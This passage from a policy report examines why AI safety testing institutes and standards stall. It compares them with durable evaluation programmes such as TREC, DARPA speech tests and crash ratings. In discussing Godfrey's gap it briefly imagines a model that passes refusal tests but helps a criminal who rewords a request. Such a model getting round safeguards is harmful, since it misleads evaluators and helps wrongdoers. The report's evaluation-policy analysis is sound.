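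The signers also left open the possibility of turning these steps into law as the technology develops, according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). An accord that has no real effect at first could therefore become the basis for regulation, but it could also give companies an argument that regulation is unnecessary.

### Evidence against simple obstruction

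AI companies have supported some of the programmes they are said to obstruct. OpenAI asked policymakers to give the US centre more money, and five large developers have signed testing agreements with it. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the Senate in May 2023 that a new agency should license the most capable models. In 2025 Anthropic proposed a national law that would require large developers to publish their safety practices.

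This support can also serve the companies' interests. In March 2025 OpenAI proposed a voluntary partnership with the federal government that would protect participating companies from state AI laws. A well-funded centre that gives private advice is much easier for a company to deal with than 50 state regulators. According to Baker Botts, Federal Trade Commission chairman Andrew Ferguson has warned that companies might use safety concerns to obtain rules that keep out competitors. A company can therefore want the government to be good at testing and still oppose giving it the power to stop a release.

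The best-documented deliberate stop is the June 2026 halt in the US centre's published model assessments. The decision reportedly came from White House officials, and no public evidence shows that an AI company asked for it. The episode supports the view that some stalls are deliberate, but it doesn't show that companies choose all of them.

Many companies need the European standards, so obstruction by companies is also a poor explanation for the delays to the standards as a whole. Small firms are the least able to prepare without a standard, and their customers may hesitate to buy until the firms can show that they follow one. The small firms' association leads the working group that finished EN 18286.

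### Separating obstruction from incapacity

Both explanations predict missed dates, so the delay itself cannot distinguish them. More detailed records could:

| Evidence | Would suggest obstruction | Would suggest incapacity |
|---|---|---|
| Records of access to models | Testers were ready, but the company kept postponing | The company offered access, but the testers lacked staff or computers |
| Comments on draft standards | The same employers raise new objections whenever editors settle the old ones | Objections come from all sides and decline as the draft improves |
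| Effect of more money and staff | Tests and drafts still wait for the same companies | Tests and drafts speed up |
| Companies' internal messages | Staff discuss how to gain time | Staff ask for clearer rules or more experts |

Each kind of evidence can have an innocent explanation. An expert may keep objecting because a draft is poor, and a company may postpone access because its model is not finished. A pattern across several models or drafts would be more convincing than any single delay, especially if the company cooperated quickly on tests that had little effect on its business and slowly on those that threatened a launch.

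Internal messages would be the most direct evidence, but they are hard to obtain. The Federal Trade Commission's investigation may force executives to testify and companies to hand over documents. But the investigation concerns unfair practices and risks to consumers, so it may not cover lobbying or work on standards.

Access records would be much easier to collect. For each model, an institute could publish the date it asked for access, the date access began, how many days it lasted, and whether it tested the version that the company released. It could also say whether the company had responded to its findings, without revealing them. None of this would help an attacker, and after a dozen models anyone could see whether the testers or the companies usually caused the delays.

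## Evaluation programmes that lasted

Some US government programmes have tested speech and translation software, search systems, face recognition and cars for decades, despite changes of president, tight budgets and results that companies disliked. UK AISI is much younger, but it is the closest equivalent in AI because it has kept publishing through a change of government and a change of name.

### How regular tests revived speech and language research

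By 1964 three American agencies, including the Defense Department and the CIA, had funded machine translation research for about a decade. Their joint group set up an advisory committee, ALPAC, led by John Pierce of Bell Telephone Laboratories (Hutchins 1996). ALPAC's 1966 report found "no immediate or predictable prospect" of useful machine translation (quoted in Hirst 2013). In 1969 Pierce also attacked speech recognition, writing that glamour and deceit blinded both funders and recipients. Funding fell sharply. DARPA paid for a five-year speech programme in the 1970s but then let the work lapse.

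Charles Wayne restarted DARPA's funding in the mid-1980s with a design that answered Pierce's complaint. Church (2017), in *Emerging trends*, argues that no other kind of programme could have won American funding at the time. A typical round had four steps:

1. DARPA paid for a shared collection of recordings or texts with the correct answers, so that every team could develop its system on the same data.
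2. The teams and their sponsors agreed on a score in advance.
3. NIST gave every team the same new material and scored the results.
4. The teams met to compare scores and explain their methods, then prepared for the next round.

The usual score for speech was the word error rate:

WER = (S + D + I) / N

A speech recognition system's word error rate is the number of words it replaces with wrong ones, leaves out or adds, divided by the number of words the person said. If someone says 100 words and the system gets five wrong, omits three and adds two, the rate is 10%. A sponsor who knows nothing about speech software can see whether that figure falls from year to year.

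*A survey of 25 years of evaluation* (Church and Hestness, 2019) reports that neither the Defense Department's side nor researchers liked shared evaluation at first. Sceptics on the Defense Department's side said that no amount of measuring would turn water into gasoline. Researchers felt they were back in first grade, being told what to do and then tested on it. But people who had objected to tests twice a year were soon testing their own systems every hour, because they could quickly see which changes worked. Some groups joined without any DARPA money because they valued the contact with other teams. A programme with such participants can survive a budget cut more easily than one that has to pay everyone.

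Church has mixed feelings about whether the programme still needed Wayne. Shared tests had become so common that it arguably didn't, but he warned that Wayne had done much more than run competitions and that researchers might not appreciate this work until they lost it. A successor would find it much harder to judge well what to test next than to copy the schedule of tests.

Translation was harder to score than speech, because a sentence can have many good translations. DARPA's 1992 tests used a comprehension exam and panels that judged how faithful each translation was. The 1993 tests scored adequacy and fluency and tried out three scoring methods (White, O'Connell and Carlson, 1993). White (1998) found the results meaningful but expensive, because the tests needed many translations and many human judges to balance out personal opinion. BLEU, a cheap automatic score that compares a system's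 output with several human translations, arrived in 2002. DARPA had therefore run useful translation tests for years without a settled measure, which is roughly the position of AI safety testers now.

### A yearly test of search systems

NIST's Text Retrieval Conference, or TREC, grew out of Wayne's work. In 1990 or 1991 he asked Donna Harman, a NIST researcher, to build a large collection of documents for a DARPA project. She proposed releasing it to everyone and holding a workshop to compare results (Rowe, Wood and colleagues, 2010, *Economic Impact Assessment of NIST's Text REtrieval Conference (TREC) Program*). Her collection had about 750,000 documents, compared with about 12,000 in the largest one in common use at the time.

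Participants receive a set of documents and questions and send back a ranked list of documents for each question. Nobody can read 750,000 documents for every question, so NIST pools the top results from many systems and asks its assessors, most of them retired intelligence analysts, to judge only those. Anything outside the pool counts as irrelevant. This could be unfair to a system that finds good documents in an unusual way, but in a check on the 1996 collection, counting the relevant documents that only one system had found raised that system's score by only 0.5% on average and 3.5% at most.

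The assessors also disagree about what is relevant. Soboroff and Awad (2026), in *The 34th Text REtrieval Conference*, explain that this matters less than it seems, because the comparison between search methods stays stable when the judgements change. That is only partly encouraging for AI testers whose judges disagree. A search company mainly wants to know which of two methods is better, but a safety tester may have to decide whether a single model is too dangerous to release, and a consistent ranking does not settle that question.

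TREC has held 34 yearly editions, during which the White House changed party six times. Participation has varied a lot:

| Year | Groups taking part |
|---|---|
| 1992 | 22 |
| 2005 | 117 |
| 2008 | 56 |
| 2011 | 121 |
| 2023 | 46 |
| 2025 | 73 |

Participation recovered after falling to 46 groups. In 2024 NIST added a task, or *track*, in which systems search for documents and then write an answer that cites them. The track drew 25 groups in its first year, and total participation rose to 68. Outside researchers organise it with NIST's data and experience, as the *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (2026) acknowledges, so NIST does not have to supply every idea or organiser.

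The 2025 edition had some of the same troubles as the US centre. NIST had an acting director, and the organisers faced what Soboroff and Awad call an "uncertain and challenging calendar", probably because of that autumn's government shutdown. The organisers held the December meeting online and postponed one new track to 2026, but ten others went ahead. NIST approved the overview for publication in March 2026 and planned another edition for that year.

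TREC was also cheap. NIST and its partners spent $29 million on it between 1991 and 2009, about $1.5 million a year in 2009 dollars. Adjusted for inflation, that is about a quarter of the US centre's budget. Rowe and colleagues estimated that each dollar produced $3.35 to $5.07 in benefits for search researchers. The lower figure includes only the benefits that survey respondents reported, while the higher one extrapolates from their answers to other American organisations.

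These figures are probably generous, because the survey asked people to put a value on something they used. Of the 93 American respondents, 77 had attended a TREC workshop, and NIST had commissioned the study. But the estimates leave out any time that ordinary people saved when searching the web. Other evidence comes from researchers who ran successive versions of their own search system on the 1992 collection. By 1997, the system's results had improved by an average of 20% to 25% a year, although nobody can say how much they would have improved without TREC.

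NIST says that most commercial search engines use technology that first appeared at TREC. Hal Varian, Google's chief economist, credited TREC with reviving search research but told Rowe and colleagues that it had less influence on web search after the early 2000s, when companies' collections became much larger than TREC's. TREC kept its schedule throughout, so a programme can avoid stalling and still fall behind the technology it tests.

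### Face recognition and crash tests

NIST's face recognition tests are closer to safety testing because a company can lose sales because of poor results. The Defense Department began comparing systems in 1993, and NIST ran larger tests of commercial products from 2002. Since 2017 developers have been able to submit software throughout the year. NIST runs it on its own computers with photographs the developers have not seen, then publishes the scores under the developers' names. Security agencies help pay for the tests and use them when choosing software.

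NIST's 2018 report covered 127 face recognition programs from 39 developers. The best program failed to find the right person in about 0.2% of searches, compared with 4% for the best one in 2014. A year later NIST reported that many programs wrongly matched Asian and African American faces 10 to 100 times as often as white faces. NIST published this finding although it embarrassed an industry whose customers included the government.

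Crash ratings have an even firmer basis. A 1972 law required the federal government to give car buyers information about how well different models protect people in a crash. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) started its ratings programme in the late 1970s. According to ABC News, it runs cars carrying dummies into walls, shares the data with the public and sets national standards. It gets its test cars from ordinary dealers, so a manufacturer cannot delay a test by refusing access. Since 2007 new cars have had to carry the ratings on their window stickers, which gives manufacturers a strong reason to care about them.

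The ratings also correlate with the risk of death in real crashes. Charles Kahane of NHTSA compared the two in *Correlation of NCAP Performance with Fatality Risk in Actual Head-On Collisions* (1994). When two cars of equal weight collided head-on, a belted driver in the car with the better rating had a 20% to 25% lower risk of dying. No AI safety test has comparable evidence, because there have been too few serious accidents to compare with the scores.

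NHTSA had no Senate-confirmed head from January 2017 to May 2022, but it kept testing and rating new cars. Changing the ratings was much harder. The agency proposed a major overhaul in December 2015, when most new cars already earned four or five stars, and did not settle on a smaller set of changes until November 2024, almost nine years later.

### UK AISI's record

UK AISI has worked for only about three years, but they include a general election and a change of name. Its public output includes the following:

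| Date | Output | Setting |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | First published test results, on five unnamed models, and Inspect, free software for running tests | Conservative government |
| November and December 2024 | Joint reports with the US centre on models from Anthropic and OpenAI | Labour government, old name |
| July 2025 | Hacking tests for the Network's agent exercise | Labour government, new name |
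| December 2025 | Frontier AI Trends Report, a summary of two years of testing | Same |
| February 2026 | The Network's open questions, with UK AISI as coordinator | Same |
| May 2026 | Estimate of how fast AI hacking ability is growing | Same |
| July 2026 | The Network's first guidance, an assessment of Kimi K3 with the US centre, and an Engineering Playbook for testers | Same |

AISI's work continued after the election and its change of name. Ian Hogarth chaired the institute under both governments. AISI also makes tools that others can use without its permission. It presented the Engineering Playbook to other institutes in Seoul as a tool for evaluation, and Inspect had already given outside testers a reason to want the institute to continue.

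But the institute hasn't faced serious political pressure. Labour wanted to keep it, and no British government has yet told it to stop publishing model assessments. The list of outputs also leaves out any tests that companies refused or ministers kept private. Three years of steady work is a good record for a new AI body, but TREC has lasted more than ten times as long.

### Comparing the programmes

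| Programme | Named owner | Recurring schedule | Legal basis | Funding | Who needs the results | Stable metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DARPA speech and language tests | Charles Wayne, then other managers | Regular rounds, at first up to two a year | DARPA's general powers | Defence research money | DARPA, to decide what to fund | Yes for speech, not at first for translation |
| TREC | Donna Harman, then other NIST researchers | Yearly | NIST's general powers | NIST and partner agencies | Researchers and search companies | Mostly; the tasks change |
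| Face recognition tests | NIST researchers | Every few years, then continuous | NIST's powers and laws on biometrics | NIST and security agencies | Agencies that buy the software | Yes |
| Crash ratings | Head of NHTSA, often acting | New cars every year | A specific law | NHTSA's yearly budget | Car buyers and manufacturers | Yes, with slow updates |
| UK AISI | Director and chair | None fixed; depends on new models | None of its own | Multi-year government plan | Ministers and AI companies | Only for some tests |
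| US centre | Acting director since July 2026 | None fixed | NIST's general powers | About $10 million, decided yearly | AI companies and security officials | Only for some tests |

The four older programmes all had a regular testing process and someone who needed the next set of results. Neither UK AISI nor the US centre has a fixed calendar, so the lack of one cannot explain why UK AISI kept publishing while the US centre mostly stopped. A calendar might still have helped the US centre. If it had published model assessments every March and September, a missed date would have been obvious, and officials would have had to explain it.

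Fewer of the surviving programmes have a law written specifically for them. TREC, like the US centre, depends on NIST's general powers. Voorhees noted in *TREC* that NIST was one of only two federal laboratories with its own authorisation, yearly appropriation and presidentially appointed head. Both programmes therefore have a secure parent agency, but White House officials still reportedly halted the centre's model assessments in June 2026.

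TREC's subject may have protected it better than its legal position did. NIST calls TREC's research "precompetitive", meaning that companies compare techniques before they turn them into products, and participants share their results openly. Nobody needs to keep a list of relevant news articles secret, but a report on a new model's hacking ability can affect a company's launch, a trade dispute and national security, which gives many more people a reason to control it.

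The metrics also stayed stable in a particular way. TREC still uses precision and recall for ordinary searches, but neither of its two original tasks lasted beyond the 1990s, and most finished tracks ran for two to five years. SPEC, a group founded in 1988 to compare computers, did something similar. It divides each machine's speed on a task by that of a reference machine, and reports the geometric mean of the n ratios:

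score = (r₁ × r₂ × … × rₙ)^(1/n)

Under SPEC's scoring method, a computer that is twice as fast as the reference machine on one task and eight times as fast on another scores 4, the square root of 2 × 8. SPEC was able to add new kinds of tasks in the 2010s without changing this method, which supports the case for keeping AI testers' reporting rules constant while letting their tasks change.

A stable score can still overstate how well a system works in practice. Church and Hestness describe "Godfrey's gap", named after the speech researcher Jack Godfrey, who saw systems do much better in research contests than on the tasks their sponsors cared about. In safety testing, this gap would be dangerous if a model refused every harmful request in the test set but helped a patient criminal who worded the request differently.

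This section discusses these older programmes because they survived, so the features they share may also be common among programmes that failed. Suppose 80 of 100 testing programmes have a yearly schedule, and a quarter of programmes survive whether or not they have one. Then 20 of the 25 survivors will have a yearly schedule, even though it made no difference. DARPA's Message Understanding Conferences also had shared data, agreed scores and repeated tests, but they ran only from 1987 to 1998, after which the research moved to other programmes.

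The programmes that lasted also had easier things to measure. Testers can count the wrong words in a transcript or measure the force on a crash-test dummy's chest. There is no agreed way to measure how much a model would help someone build a biological weapon, and testers cannot let anyone build one to find out.

### Which remedies have evidence

| Proposed remedy | Status | Best support | Main weakness |
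|---|---|---|---|
| A yearly exercise | Some evidence | TREC's 34 editions and estimated benefits | Nobody has separated the schedule's effect from that of the shared data |
| A legal mandate | Mixed evidence | Decades of crash ratings | Agencies missed all four deadlines in the AI in Government Act |
| A published delivery tracker | Indirect evidence | Large agencies responded well in 2024, when the White House tracked their plans on one site | Agencies can satisfy it with poor work |
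| A director with a fixed term | Only plausible | Agencies with long vacancies perform worse | The government may still remove the director |
| Small drafting groups | Only plausible | Drafting took most of the time spent on EN 18286 | No finished standard shows that they save time |
| Interim guidance with a review date | Only plausible | TREC regularly ends and replaces its tracks | Officials can ignore the date |

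A yearly exercise has the best support, but a meeting alone may not achieve much. In the survey by Rowe and colleagues, 85% of those who used TREC's test collections called them very important for research, while 55% of those who attended its workshops said the same of the workshops. It would therefore help if the Network built each exercise around data and records that institutes can reuse. A fixed date also makes it easier to go ahead without everyone. When TREC's organisers could not run one track in 2025, they postponed it to 2026 and ran the rest. Similarly, an institute that lacks staff for one joint test could join the next, while the other nine went ahead.

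The reused material would need regular replacement as models become too capable for it. TREC has trouble evaluating generative AI because assessors cannot reuse their old judgements for newly written answers, as they could for a fixed set of documents. In 2026 it planned to test automated ways of judging answers, which could eventually help AI institutes with the same problem.

A legal mandate protects a programme's existence better than its quality or openness. Crash ratings benefit from one law that requires the government to inform the public and another that requires the results to be displayed on the car. H.R. 9363 would address the US centre's recent trouble more directly if it required the director to publish at least a short unclassified summary of each assessment by a set date, though this would only help if the government complied.

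A delivery tracker is cheap and could start without a new law. Each entry would give the promised product, its owner, the original and current dates, and the party whose approval it is waiting for, so that people know whom to contact about a delay. The best evidence for tracking is still indirect, since the 2024 agencies also had a template and a recent presidential order. Tracking may also carry a risk, because in the Nigerian study of civil service projects, heavier monitoring was associated with fewer completed projects. A tracker should therefore cover only a few important products, not daily work.

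A fixed term would give a director time to finish a three-year standard. It may not prevent an early dismissal, but it would at least draw attention to it. President Trump dismissed FBI director James Comey in 2017, less than four years into a ten-year term. Career researchers at NIST led TREC in turn without fixed terms, which supports the case for a deputy from the permanent staff.

Small drafting groups should save time when the difficulty is writing a coherent text, but they help less when members disagree about what the text should require. A group of six can write a clear rule on human oversight in a month and then spend a year defending it to everyone who did not help draft it.

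Interim guidance suits subjects such as agent testing, where methods are useful but likely to change. An institute could publish guidance that is valid for 12 months and name the person who must renew, revise or withdraw it. If nobody acts by then, the guidance could lose its official status automatically, because the crash ratings show how long an old test can last while officials discuss its replacement. Automatic expiry is sensible for voluntary advice but a poor default for a binding safety rule, since a company that disliked the rule could end it by delaying the review.
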